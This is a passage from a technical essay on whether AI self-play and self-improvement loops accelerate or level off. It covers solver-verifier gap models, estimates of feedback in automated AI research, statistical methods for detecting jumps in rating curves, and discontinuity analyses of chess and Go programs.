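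The board-game experiments allow a rough estimate of p on the playing-strength scale. If strength grows as compute to the power α, and compute is supplied at a constant rate, then p = 1 − 1/α. This makes p 0.2 for Hex (α = 1.25) and about −0.8 for Connect Four and Pentago (α = 0.55). For any positive α, p is below 1. However, these exponents describe the best results across many runs, so they don't measure the feedback within a single run.

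To measure p within a run, researchers would need to keep the algorithm, settings and compute constant. They would also need frequent checkpoints and several seeds, because rating noise can easily hide the small gains between neighbouring checkpoints. Even then, the curve would show only how learning speed and skill change together. To test whether better games cause faster learning, researchers could train identical copies of one network, some on games from a weak checkpoint and others on games from a strong one, and compare how fast they improve.

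### A loop that runs on a gap

For language models that judge their own answers, there is a more specific model of the feedback. It rests on an idea that Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, formalised as the generation-verification gap. A model generates many answers to a question and scores them itself, and the researchers keep the answers it rates highly. The gap is

gap = average quality of the answers kept − average quality of all answers

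If 40% of all the answers are right and 50% of the kept answers are right, the gap is 10 percentage points. Training on the kept answers teaches the model to produce answers like them. If training copied their quality perfectly, the gain in that round would equal the gap. Otherwise the gain can differ from the gap by as much as the copying error.

Song and colleagues measured the gap in models from several families, with 128 answers per question. For small or weak models such as Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, the gap was zero or negative under nearly every verification method, so those models had almost nothing to learn from their own judgement. Under some methods, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew with the compute used for the original training. But when they repeated the loop, the gap fell to about zero within a few rounds, and the answers became less varied. Larger models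 did not take longer to reach that point.

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into equations for the whole course of training. The equations use two measures of uncertainty, and lower is better for both. The solver's uncertainty, Us, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to an answer it has just generated. The verifier's uncertainty, Uv, is the same average for an answer selected from 16 that the model generates and scores. The selection procedure discards the low-scoring answers and, from the rest, keeps the one the model is most certain of, adjusted for length.

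The model then trains on the selected answers. Sun and colleagues assume that both uncertainties fall at speeds proportional to a driving force E, which depends on the gap between them:

dUs/dt = −a × E, dUv/dt = −b × E, E = k × (Us − Uv)

Here t counts epochs, or passes through the training questions, and a, b and k are constants. The full version subtracts a further constant from E, so that the gap can level off above zero. Without that constant, subtracting the second equation from the first gives the speed at which the gap G = Us − Uv changes:

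dG/dt = −k × (a − b) × G

The solution is

G(t) = G(0) × e^(−k(a−b)t)

and if a is greater than b, both uncertainties approach the same limit:

limit = (a × Uv(0) − b × Us(0)) / (a − b)

Suppose that Us starts at 0.60 and Uv at 0.40, with a = 0.5, b = 0.2 and k = 1. The gap between them shrinks by about 26% each epoch, because e^(−0.3) is about 0.74. Both approach (0.5 × 0.40 − 0.2 × 0.60)/0.3, or about 0.267.

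| Epoch | Solver's uncertainty Us | Verifier's uncertainty Uv | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.514 | 0.365 | 0.148 |
| 2 | 0.450 | 0.340 | 0.110 |
| 5 | 0.341 | 0.296 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.283 | 0.273 | 0.010 |

The solver ends up better than the verifier was at the start, because the verifier improves too. But the loop learns from the gap between the two, and training closes that gap. This is the earlier equation with p = 0 and a ceiling, so performance converges exponentially to the ceiling rather than growing exponentially.

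### What if the verifier improves faster?

The levelling off depends on assuming that a is greater than b. If they are equal, the gap never changes. With both at 0.5, the two uncertainties would fall by a constant 0.1 per epoch, and Uv would reach zero after four epochs.

If the values are swapped, so that a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the gap grows by 35% per epoch and both uncertainties fall faster and faster. This is the runaway feedback that supporters of exponential growth have in mind, but it would end after about 2.6 epochs, when the verifier's uncertainty would reach zero and could fall no further. The solver's uncertainty would still be 0.44. If Uv then stayed at zero, the gap would equal Us, and the solver would go back to converging exponentially.

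Sun and colleagues assumed that the model's ability to solve problems improves faster than its ability to judge answers, so their equations can't prove that self-improvement must level off. The assumption is sensible for the training they studied, which directly teaches the model to produce the selected answers and improves its judgement only as a side effect. They also saw the gap between the two abilities narrow in their experiments.

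Researchers can train the verifier as well. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), the trained verifier gives feedback while the generator learns, but a reliable check of the answers still determines the reward. The generator improved 30% beyond the plateau of ordinary training with checkable rewards. The paper suggests repeating the process, since a better generator produces harder attempts for the verifier to learn from. The result shows that the plateau can rise, but sustained acceleration would require the verifier to keep getting ahead of the generator in each round.

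Adding a stronger model had a smaller effect in Sun and colleagues' experiments. Llama-3.2-3B's score on the training questions of a mathematics test rose from 36.0% to 49.2% when it learned from itself, and to an average of 52.5% when some of the answers came from the much stronger DeepSeek-V3. On an easier test, the outside answers slightly lowered its score.

### How well do the equations fit?

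Sun and colleagues trained four small models for ten epochs and fitted exponential curves to the uncertainties. For Phi-4-mini, the curves explained more than 90% of the variation on both mathematics tests and with both scoring methods. The gap also closed at a speed roughly proportional to its size, as the equations require. In 15 of 16 comparisons, adding the gap's previous value did not significantly improve predictions of its next change, which supports the assumption that the change depends only on the current gap.

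As with the shorter runs described earlier, other curves might fit these ten epochs just as well. A harder test would compare the exponential with a power law that also levels off, especially on predictions of later epochs.

A more serious limit is that U measures how sure the model is, and a model can become very sure of wrong answers. On GSM8k, a test of school mathematics, accuracy rose as uncertainty fell, with correlations between −0.96 and −0.99. On the harder Math test, the correlation for Phi-3.5-mini was about +0.17, so falling uncertainty did not indicate progress. After several epochs on that test, accuracy and uncertainty fell together for both Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-3-mini. Sun and colleagues think the selection step had picked wrong answers that the models were confident about.

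*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) separates the two measures more clearly. In its experiments, a loop that trained on its own conclusions stayed perfectly consistent with the evidence it accepted, but its accuracy on an outside test hardly changed. Two loops that used independent observations ended with accuracies 0.45 and 0.46 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and one of them scored perfectly. A smooth exponential fall in uncertainty therefore doesn't show that a loop's answers are becoming more accurate.

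### When AI systems improve the algorithm

The learning method stays largely fixed in every example described so far except the Dota project. AlphaZero's network changes with every training step, but its search rule and loss function do not. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, makes a similar distinction between bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed outside standard and tends to converge, and open-ended self-improvement, in which a system also changes the methods or standards of improvement. Nearly all the papers surveyed belong to the first group.

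The Dota bot depended on engineers to find better features and algorithms. If AI systems did that work, and the resulting systems did it better still, the loop would improve the algorithm itself instead of leaving it fixed. This is usually what people mean by recursive self-improvement. Evidence that self-play levels off doesn't settle whether such a loop would too, because changing the algorithm can raise the level of performance that training can reach.

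The same equation can describe both loops. In Burtsev's model, better AI makes research more productive, while each advance makes the next one harder to find. If both effects are constant and there is no delay, the model reduces to dS/dt = c × S^p, with

p = 1 + strength of the feedback − rate at which research gets harder

The threshold is again p = 1, where the two effects cancel. In the simplest version of the model, hiring more researchers or buying more chips raises c and leaves p unchanged. Fast progress therefore doesn't show that AI research is speeding itself up, and a loop that has crossed the threshold may at first look like ordinary progress.

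Burtsev also accounts for the time needed to build each new system. If feedback is 1.2 times as strong as the increase in research difficulty, one development cycle can multiply a small extra gain by at most 1.2, however fast research goes within the cycle. If the current approach has a limit, research becomes so hard near it that the amplification ends.

### Is the feedback in AI research strong enough?

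Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026, tried to put numbers on this loop. They ask whether AI could keep accelerating AI research without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. Their condition for the main loop is

(return to research) × (research gained per unit of AI capability) × (capability gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1

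Algorithmic efficiency rises when a model of given ability takes less compute to train. They set the first factor to 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to this index, so the third factor is about 6.5 in the formula's units. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%.

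They estimate that the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Staff at Anthropic, which makes Claude, have since reported working about four times as fast with AI. A fourfold speedup over 16 points is 9% per point, whereas reaching the threshold would have required a speedup of more than ninefold. At 9%, one extra point leads to enough extra research for only about 0.56 of another point, so the effect gets weaker with each round.

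Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and its result is sensitive to the inputs. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, a higher estimate included in their review, and the other inputs stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, which the 9% would exceed. Other corrections would make the feedback look weaker. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold speed-up is very likely too high. Total research inputs may also have grown much faster than assumed, because OpenAI has reported rapid growth in the computing power its coding systems use for research. It is therefore a reasonable best guess that the feedback is not yet strong enough, but the margin of error is wide, and Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger.

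Even if the loop crossed the threshold, the acceleration could be short. Suppose that training requires two processes of equal cost and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process free would only double overall efficiency, and all further progress would then depend on the other. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of short acceleration a growth spurt. They also expect AI to speed up work that is easy to check, such as optimising code, before work that requires judging which ideas are worth pursuing.

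The opposing view is that full automation is close and will change the pace completely. CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, who says the loop speeds up as AI does more of the work, because AI works much faster than humans. Anthropic reports that Claude now leads 26% of its model research and development, under human supervision. Elon Musk expects his company xAI to automate the process fully no later than 2027. But John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says that models have helped build their successors for years, and that attempts to have AI train and improve new systems have brought minor gains but no big creative leaps.

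Speed alone would raise c rather than p. Aguirre's argument is stronger if each new model also takes over more of the work, because research then speeds up as capability rises, which is feedback. The present figures might understate this feedback. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times, unless experiments or computing power held it back. Most of the speed-up would come from automating the last part of the work, so an average from years when humans did most of the work is a poor guide to how strong the feedback could become.

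## How can statistics tell a jump from a smooth curve?

A sudden rise in a rating curve may be a real jump, a fast but smooth rise, or chance error from playing too few games. To tell these apart, researchers should choose the scale and the axis before they see the results. They can then estimate the rating errors, fit several curves, compare how well they predict later checkpoints, and repeat the training with other random seeds.

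### Choosing the scale and the axis first

A real jump stays a jump on every horizontal axis, because rescaling the axis can't fill in the missing levels of skill. But a change of slope may disappear, since a curve that bends on a linear axis can be straight on a logarithmic one. The vertical scale matters too. All-or-nothing scores can make smooth progress look like a jump, and a plot of playing strength makes late Elo gains look much larger than early ones.

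A researcher who tries three scales and three axes has nine chances of finding a striking plot. Choosing the scale and axis in advance removes that freedom, especially if the researcher also specifies how large a gain will count as a jump and over how short a stretch. Elo is a sensible scale for games.

### How many games does a rating need?

Suppose a checkpoint plays n games, without draws, against an opponent whose rating is known, and its chance of winning each game is p. The standard error of its rating is approximately

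rating error = 400 / (ln 10 × √(n × p × (1 − p)))

About two thirds of measured ratings fall within one standard error of the true rating, and 95% within about two. Against an equal opponent (p = 0.5), the standard error after n games is 347/√n Elo points, which is 40 points after about 75 games and 10 points after about 1,200. Games against an opponent that the checkpoint beats 90% of the time are less informative, so the same precision takes 2.8 times as many.

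Jones compared his best Hex players with a perfect player over 128 games, which gives an error of about 31 points. That sample is large enough to show that his players were close to perfect play, but too small to detect a remaining gap of 20 points.

Looking for the steepest part of a plot is a poor way to find a jump, because the measured gain between two checkpoints includes the errors of both ratings. If each rating has a standard error of 40 points, the gain has a standard error of √2 × 40, or about 57. In a run that steadily gains 50 points per checkpoint, about one measured gain in five would then be negative. Over ten checkpoints, the chance of at least one measured gain of 150 points or more, three times the true value, would be about 30%.

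### Fitting the rival curves

The next step is to fit several curves to the same ratings. In their formulas, t is the checkpoint number, and the other letters are constants chosen to fit the data.

| Curve | Rating at checkpoint t | Constants |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + b × t | 2 |
| Logarithmic curve | a + b × ln t | 2 |
| Power law | a + b × t^p | 3 |
| Exponential convergence | M − A × e^(−kt) | 3 |
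| Sigmoid | L + H / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))) | 4 |
| Line with a change point | a + b × t, plus s after checkpoint c | 4 |

The power law needs the constant a because the zero point of the Elo scale is arbitrary. Without a, adding 1,000 points to every rating could change whether a power law fits. The change point in the last row shifts the level of the line. Another version of the model changes the slope instead, which would mean learning sped up or slowed down without a jump.

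As with the language-model runs, several curves may fit the same data well. In *ROSETTA* (2026), a robotics paper, a power law, a logarithmic curve and a saturating exponential each explained more than 78% of the variation in all three datasets, and the best fit varied between datasets. The paper's main conclusion, that growth slows down, holds for all three curves.

### Why the start of a sigmoid looks exponential

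For a sigmoid that starts near zero, playing strength is

S = M / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

M is the ceiling and m is the time at which strength reaches half of it. Long before m, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the curve is almost the same as

E = M × e^(k(t − m))

which is pure exponential growth. Dividing one by the other gives S/E = 1 − S/M. A player at 1% of the ceiling is therefore only 1% below the exponential curve. The table compares an exponential that doubles in each period with two sigmoids that begin in the same way.

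| Time | Exponential | Sigmoid, ceiling 10,000 | Sigmoid, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| 7 | 128 | 126 | 113 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 |

An error of 40 Elo points changes estimated playing strength by about 26%. With errors of that size, the sigmoid with a ceiling of 1,000 differs from the exponential by one standard error only once strength passes about 200. Fitting makes the two curves even harder to distinguish, because a slightly slower exponential can match the sigmoid more closely. A sigmoid with a higher ceiling M and a later midpoint m also has the same start, so early data can't reveal the ceiling and any early forecast of it comes from the choice of formula.

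### Comparing the fits

A curve with more constants can nearly always get closer to the data, so a fair comparison has to penalise them. The two usual measures are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k × ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of fitted constants, n is the number of checkpoints, and L is the likelihood of the measured ratings under the best-fitting version of the curve. Lower values are better. If the rating errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard error σ, then −2 ln L is a fixed number plus

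misfit = sum of (measured rating − fitted rating)² / σ²

An extra constant lowers the AIC only if it reduces the misfit by more than 2. It lowers the BIC only if the reduction is more than ln n, which is 2.3 for ten checkpoints and 4.6 for a hundred. Both measures can only compare curves fitted to the same ratings on the same scale, so neither can compare a fit to Elo with a fit to win rates.

With few data points, the AIC penalizes complicated curves too little. A corrected version, the AICc, adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1) for a curve with k constants fitted to n points. With ten checkpoints, going from three constants to five then raises the penalty by 15 points instead of 4. *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (Großmann, Grunert and Runge, 2026) used the AICc to choose between four curves for networks that predict how metals respond to light. The best-scoring curve was a power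 law whose exponent rises from between 0.15 and 0.18 to about 0.4 as the training data grows. But the study used only seven dataset sizes, and just two or three are above the size where the exponent changes. Networks with about a million parameters followed a simple power law, so the change wasn't a fixed property of the task.

The curve that fits best can still fit poorly, so researchers should also look at the residuals, the differences between the measured and fitted ratings. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, residuals that form a pattern may mean that the formula does not capture a change of regime.

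A harder test is to fit each curve to the earlier checkpoints, predict the later ones, and compare the errors. Predicting checkpoints left out of the middle is easier, because the curve only has to fill a gap. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) distinguishes these two tests in a study of models that process images and text. On the middle cases, its simpler formula did at least as well as the more flexible one. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) adds that a forecast becomes less certain the further it extends beyond the data, even if the formula is right.

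### Can ten checkpoints reveal a 100-point jump?

Suppose a run has ten checkpoints, a true slope of 50 Elo points per checkpoint, and an extra step of 100 points after the fifth. The true ratings are then 50, 100, 150, 200, 250, 400, 450, 500, 550 and 600. A researcher who knows where to look fits

rating = a + b × t + s × d

where d is 0 up to the fifth checkpoint and 1 afterwards. The estimate of the step s has a standard error of

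σ / √(2.5 − 12.5²/82.5) = 1.28σ

The 2.5 is the sum of the squared deviations of d from its average, 82.5 is the same sum for t, and 12.5 is the sum of the products of the two deviations. We subtract 12.5²/82.5 because a steeper line can fit much of the step. The best straight line through the true ratings has a slope of 65 instead of 50, and it misses them by at most 42 points.

With rating errors of 40 points, the standard error of the step is 51 points. A two-sided 5% test requires an estimate at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which is 101 points here. The true step is 100 points, just below that cutoff, so the test detects it in 49% of runs. If the researcher already knew the slope, the standard error would fall to 25 points and the test would detect the step in 98% of runs.

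With rating errors of 10 points, the standard error of the step is 13 points. The step is then 7.8 standard errors high, so the test almost always detects it.

The chance of detecting a step of a given size depends mainly on the total number of games. If the errors are independent, ten checkpoints with 75 games each give nearly the same precision as 30 checkpoints with 25 games each, but the 30 checkpoints locate the step more exactly. An 80% chance of detecting a 100-point step takes about 1,600 games in total, and a 50-point step takes four times as many.

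Forecasting from the first half of the run is less sensitive. A line fitted to the first five checkpoints predicts a rating of 300 for the sixth, where the true rating is 400. With errors of 40, the 95% range for the measured rating is 114 points either way, so the 100-point gap falls within it. By the tenth checkpoint the range has grown to 194 points either way. With errors of 10, the range is only 28 points either way at the sixth checkpoint and 48 at the tenth, and the step is obvious at every checkpoint from the sixth on.

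### What changes when the researcher has to search

Usually nobody knows in advance where a jump would be, so the natural method is to try every possible change point and keep the one with the strongest evidence. In the example, seven possible change points have at least two checkpoints on each side.

In a steady run with no step, each of the seven tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests were independent, at least one would give a false alarm in 1 − 0.95^7, or 30%, of runs. Because they all use the same ten ratings, the true rate is lower, about a quarter. Even if the AIC counts the step's position as one more constant, roughly one steady run in five would still appear to contain a step.

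The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of positions. Each test then has a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, and the cutoff rises from 1.96 to 2.69 standard errors. The table shows how much harder this makes it to detect a real jump when the rating errors are 40 points.

| Rule for accepting the step | Reduction in misfit needed | False alarms in steady runs | Chance of finding the step |
|---|---|---|---|
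| AIC, position known | 2.0 | 16% | 70% |
| BIC, position known | 2.3 | 13% | 67% |
| 5% test, position known | 3.8 | 5% | 49% |
| 5% test, corrected for seven positions | 7.2 | 5% at most | 23% |

The last figure is the chance of finding the step in exactly the right place. With errors of 10 points, all four rules find it almost every time.

Bonferroni's correction is slightly too strict because the tests overlap. Simulation avoids this problem. The researcher fits the best smooth curve, generates thousands of artificial records by adding realistic errors to it, and runs the full search on each one. A jump in the real record counts only if its evidence is stronger than the strongest evidence in 95% of the artificial records. The same method works when the smooth curve is a sigmoid. This matters because, if the true curve bends, a model with a jump can fit better than a straight line even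 when no jump occurred.

### Neighbouring checkpoints are not independent

These calculations assume that the errors in the ratings are independent, which is often false. Neighbouring checkpoints share most of what the network has learned, so a temporary weakness can affect several in a row. They also often play the same opponents, so an error in one opponent's rating shifts all their ratings.

Ratings are especially misleading when each checkpoint is rated only against the one before it. A chance result in one match then shifts every later rating by the same amount, which looks exactly like a lasting jump. With 75 games per match, about a third of steady runs would contain at least one false step of more than 80 points over nine matches. The errors also add up, so the standard error grows from 40 points to 120 by the tenth checkpoint.

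Frequent testing can create false confidence in another way. Take a plateau with 100 checkpoints, rating errors of 40 points, and a correlation of 0.9 between the errors of neighbouring checkpoints. For estimating an average, n correlated ratings are worth roughly

n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between neighbours. That makes these 100 checkpoints worth about five. If a researcher ignores the correlation and compares the average of the first 50 ratings with that of the last 50, the calculated standard error is 8 points, but the true one is about 30. A supposed 5% test would then report a change in about 60% of runs, although nothing had changed.

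Rating every checkpoint against the same fixed set of outside opponents avoids a chain of comparisons between checkpoints. Simulated records should have the same correlation as the real record, which researchers can estimate from the residuals. This correlation is hard to estimate from only ten checkpoints, so repeated runs are safer to rely on in that case.

### Curves with smooth breaks

Some records bend without jumping. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a flexible formula for them, the smoothly broken power law. With one break it is

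y = a + b × x^(−c0) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c1 × f)

Here y is a measure of performance such as error, and x is the quantity that increases, such as compute or training steps. The constant a is the limit that y approaches. While x is well below d, the last bracket is close to 1 and the distance from the limit follows a power law with exponent c0. Once x is well above d, the exponent becomes c0 + c1. Smaller values of the constant f make this change sharper. Each further break adds another bracket with three more constants.

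This formula predicted held-out results with lower error than any of four simpler formulas on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks. Caballero and colleagues also applied it successfully to Neumann and Gros's AlphaZero results on Connect Four. They choose the number of breaks by holding back the last few points they would otherwise fit and keeping the version that best predicts those points.

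That precaution is necessary because, as Caballero and colleagues acknowledge, the formula can fit any smooth curve if it has enough breaks. It needs two breaks to imitate a jump, one where the steep part begins and one where it ends. A formula with two breaks has nine constants, so fitting it to ten checkpoints would leave almost no data to test the fit. A break is also a much weaker condition than a jump. Caballero and colleagues count any curve with at least one break as "emergent" behaviour, which would include many ordinary changes of slope.

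Later tests were less favourable to the broken power law. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, fitted several formulas to the runs that used less compute in nine datasets and predicted the results of those that used the most. The broken power law with two breaks was never more accurate than M4, a simpler formula that levels off at both ends. It was also less accurate than the standard scaling formula for language models on seven of the nine datasets. Overfitting may not be the only reason, since the broken power law had to combine model size and data into a single quantity, while the standard formula used both. However, M4 also had to combine them, and the broken power law's extra constants did not make it more accurate than M4.

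A smaller extension may be enough when the slope changes gradually. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, predicted the error of robot models with

L(C) = A × C^(α − γ ln C) + E

C is compute, E is the lowest possible error, and A and α are the constants of an ordinary power law. The only other constant, γ, lets the slope change gradually as compute grows. The formula reportedly predicted results well beyond the range of compute used to fit it.

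None of these formulas can predict a sharp break from data that stop well before it. Caballero and colleagues showed this with small networks learning to add four-digit numbers. The break came at about 415 training examples, but they needed results from networks trained on at least 720 to predict the rest of the curve. When they simulated the curve without noise, they still needed data up to about 415. Running more seeds can therefore make a forecast less noisy without revealing a sharp break beyond the data.

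### How averaging hides jumps and wide gaps create them

Repeating the training shows whether a jump comes from the method or is specific to one run, but averaging the runs can hide the jump. For example, if three runs that differ only in seed jump from 100 to 400 at three consecutive checkpoints, one run at each, their average rises steadily from 100 to 200, 300 and then 400.

| Checkpoint | Run A | Run B | Run C | Average |
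|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 400 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 4 | 400 | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| 5 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 6 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |

The average rating across runs can rise in a straight line from 100 to 400 even if no run ever has a rating of 200 or 300. The points on Caballero and colleagues' addition curves are averages over more than 600 or 1,000 seeds, so the curves' smoothness is weak evidence that a single network learns to add gradually.

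Plotting every run separately solves this. Lining the runs up at their largest gains before averaging them would create jumps out of noise. With ten checkpoints and rating errors of 40 points, the largest measured gain in a run with no real progress averages roughly 85 points, so the aligned average would show a jump of that size.

A better method is to run the corrected search on each seed and count how many runs show a jump. If the false-alarm rate is 5%, three or more apparent jumps in ten steady runs would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. Averaging runs is useful when they would all jump at the same point, for example because the researchers changed a setting there. In the worked example, averaging four runs halves the rating error to 20 points and raises the chance of finding the step from 49% to 97%, if the runs differ only by rating error. Playing four times as many games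 with a single run has the same effect but gives evidence about only that run.

Wide gaps between checkpoints cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a run stays at 100 until step 4,000, rises smoothly by 30 points every 100 steps, and levels off at 400 at step 5,000. Tests at steps 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 give 100, 100 and 400, which looks like a jump. Tests every 250 steps during the rise give 100, 175, 250, 325 and 400.

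A claim about a jump should state how many training steps separate the measurements before and after it, as in "300 points within 2,000 steps". If the researchers saved enough checkpoints, they can narrow this gap by testing the checkpoint in the middle, then the one in the middle of whichever half contains the rise, and so on. Four such tests would narrow 2,000 steps to 125. If they saved too few, they can resume training from the last checkpoint before the rise and save more often. Resuming several times with different random seeds would also show whether the rise comes back at the same point.

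### A real case from a card game

*The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play* (Zou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how these precautions change a conclusion. GuanDan is a Chinese card game for two teams of two, played in matches of several rounds. The researchers trained one version of a program on the results of rounds and matches. A second version also learned from how much each round changed its team's estimated chance of winning the match. They wanted to know whether the second version would pull ahead as training continued.

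Both versions trained with ten matched seeds, starting from the same parent program. Each run had eight iterations, numbered 0 to 7, with 250 new matches per iteration. After every iteration, the two versions from the same seed played 200 pairs of matches. Both matches in a pair used the same conditions, but the programs swapped teams. Two wins counted as 1, a split as 0 and two losses as −1.

At the final iteration, the second version was behind on average, and the ordinary 95% interval lay entirely below zero. This would suggest that the extra signal had started to do harm if it were the only iteration inspected. Inspecting eight iterations gives eight chances of a false alarm, so Zou and colleagues also calculated simultaneous confidence bands, which are wide enough to contain the whole true curve in 95% of experiments. At the final iteration, this wider band included zero.

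Zou and colleagues found no clear late trend in the difference between the two versions either, although both became stronger than the parent. From iteration 4 to iteration 7, the difference changed by −0.0175 (95% interval −0.116 to 0.0925), or about −6 Elo points (roughly −40 to +32). The average slope was −0.0116 per iteration, and its interval also included zero. The data still leave room for a moderate trend in either direction. Zou and colleagues added this analysis after the main experiment, so they treat it as a check rather than a confirmed result.

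A single seed would have led to a very different conclusion. The researchers selected one checkpoint of the second version for a final test of 1,000 pairs, where it won 57% of its matches against its counterpart. That is a lead of about 50 Elo points, with an interval clearly above zero. They then trained five more pairs of runs, and the second version did worse in all five. More matches with the original checkpoint would have measured its lead more precisely, but only new training runs could show that the lead was not typical of the method.

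## Did self-play systems break with the earlier trend in their games?

Researchers can repeat a training run with new seeds, but the history of the best published programs happened only once, and nearly every program in it uses a different method. A jump in this history has a looser meaning, which is that a program arrived years earlier than expected from the previous trend. By the end of 2017, DeepMind's Go programs were about ten years ahead of that trend. The longest chess record shows no such jump, but it leaves out AlphaZero.

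### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, asks how long the old trend would have needed to produce the new result. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the calculation:

discontinuity in years = (new record − last record) / (earlier progress per year) − years since the last record

Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of at least ten years "substantial" and one of at least a hundred years "large". It also calls a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judges that the new point clearly departs from an established trend, rather than merely missing a line drawn through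 scattered data.

The size of a discontinuity depends as much on the earlier rate of progress as on the size of the gain. A gain of 1,000 Elo points in one year is a 19-year discontinuity if programs had been gaining 50 points a year, but a four-year one if they had been gaining 200. The researchers also have to choose the earlier trend, which they usually assume is linear or exponential. When progress seems to have entered a faster phase, they start a new trend at the third point.

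AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from ship sizes to explosives. Twenty of the trends had at least one substantial discontinuity. Ten events caused large and robust discontinuities, including nuclear weapons, which were about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend in energy per unit of weight. AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so these figures overstate how common jumps are.

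### Chess: a steady record without AlphaZero

Chess is one of the 18 trends with no substantial discontinuity. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* compares the top chess program rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018 with a straight line. The ratings come from the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which has programs play thousands of games against each other on standard hardware.

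The largest departure from the earlier trend was a four-year discontinuity in 2008, though an earlier AI Impacts page dates it to 2007 and gives its size as slightly more than five years. Part of the jump came from faster test hardware, because the SSDF moved some programs to a faster computer just as a stronger version of the chess program Rybka appeared. The average program on the SSDF list gained 120 points at that time, and the top rating rose roughly 120 points more there than on other lists, where the hardware stayed the same.

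Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) continues the record to 2023. Its ratings up to 2019 also come mainly from the SSDF, so the two curves are not independent evidence.

A bigger weakness for this question is that the SSDF list omits Deep Blue, the special-purpose IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero, which DeepMind never released. These are two of the systems most likely to have caused a jump. Still, adding AlphaZero would probably not change the result much. It was about 100 Elo points ahead of Stockfish. That lead would be a ten-year discontinuity only if chess programs had been gaining less than 10 points a year, and they had been improving several times faster.

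Famous matches can also be a poor guide to when programs overtook humans. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, the top rating on the SSDF list did not pass the highest human rating until 2006, nine years after Deep Blue's victory.

### Go: eleven years ahead, in four steps

AI Impacts' published case studies don't include Go. *Discontinuous Progress*, an independent follow-up, quotes the group's list of research projects, which describes recent Go programs, adjusted for hardware, as a particularly important case to check. The closest published result is in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), which found that programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level, though progress could still have been very steep at the end of that period.

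In a 2021 discussion with Ajeya Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a rough estimate for Go. He put earlier progress at about 200 Elo points a year, and he read DeepMind's ratings as placing AlphaGo Zero (which he calls AlphaZero) about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken about 16 years instead of five, so the discontinuity was about 11 years.

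Those 11 years can be divided up using DeepMind's ratings for the versions in between. The table uses an assumed gap of 36 months between the 2012 program and AlphaGo Fan.

| Program | Date | Rating | Gain | Months since last entry | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best program of 2012 | 2012 | about 1,985 | – | – | – |
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | 1,159 | 36 | 2.8 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 595 | 5 | 2.6 |
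| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 1,119 | 10 | 4.8 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 327 | 9 | 0.9 |

No single step equals ten years of progress at the earlier rate, although together the steps do. If the researchers started a new trend from the first two AlphaGo versions, which are 595 points and five months apart, AlphaGo Master would be roughly on trend. So the Go record can show one substantial discontinuity or a two-year burst of progress, depending on how many of DeepMind's programs it includes.

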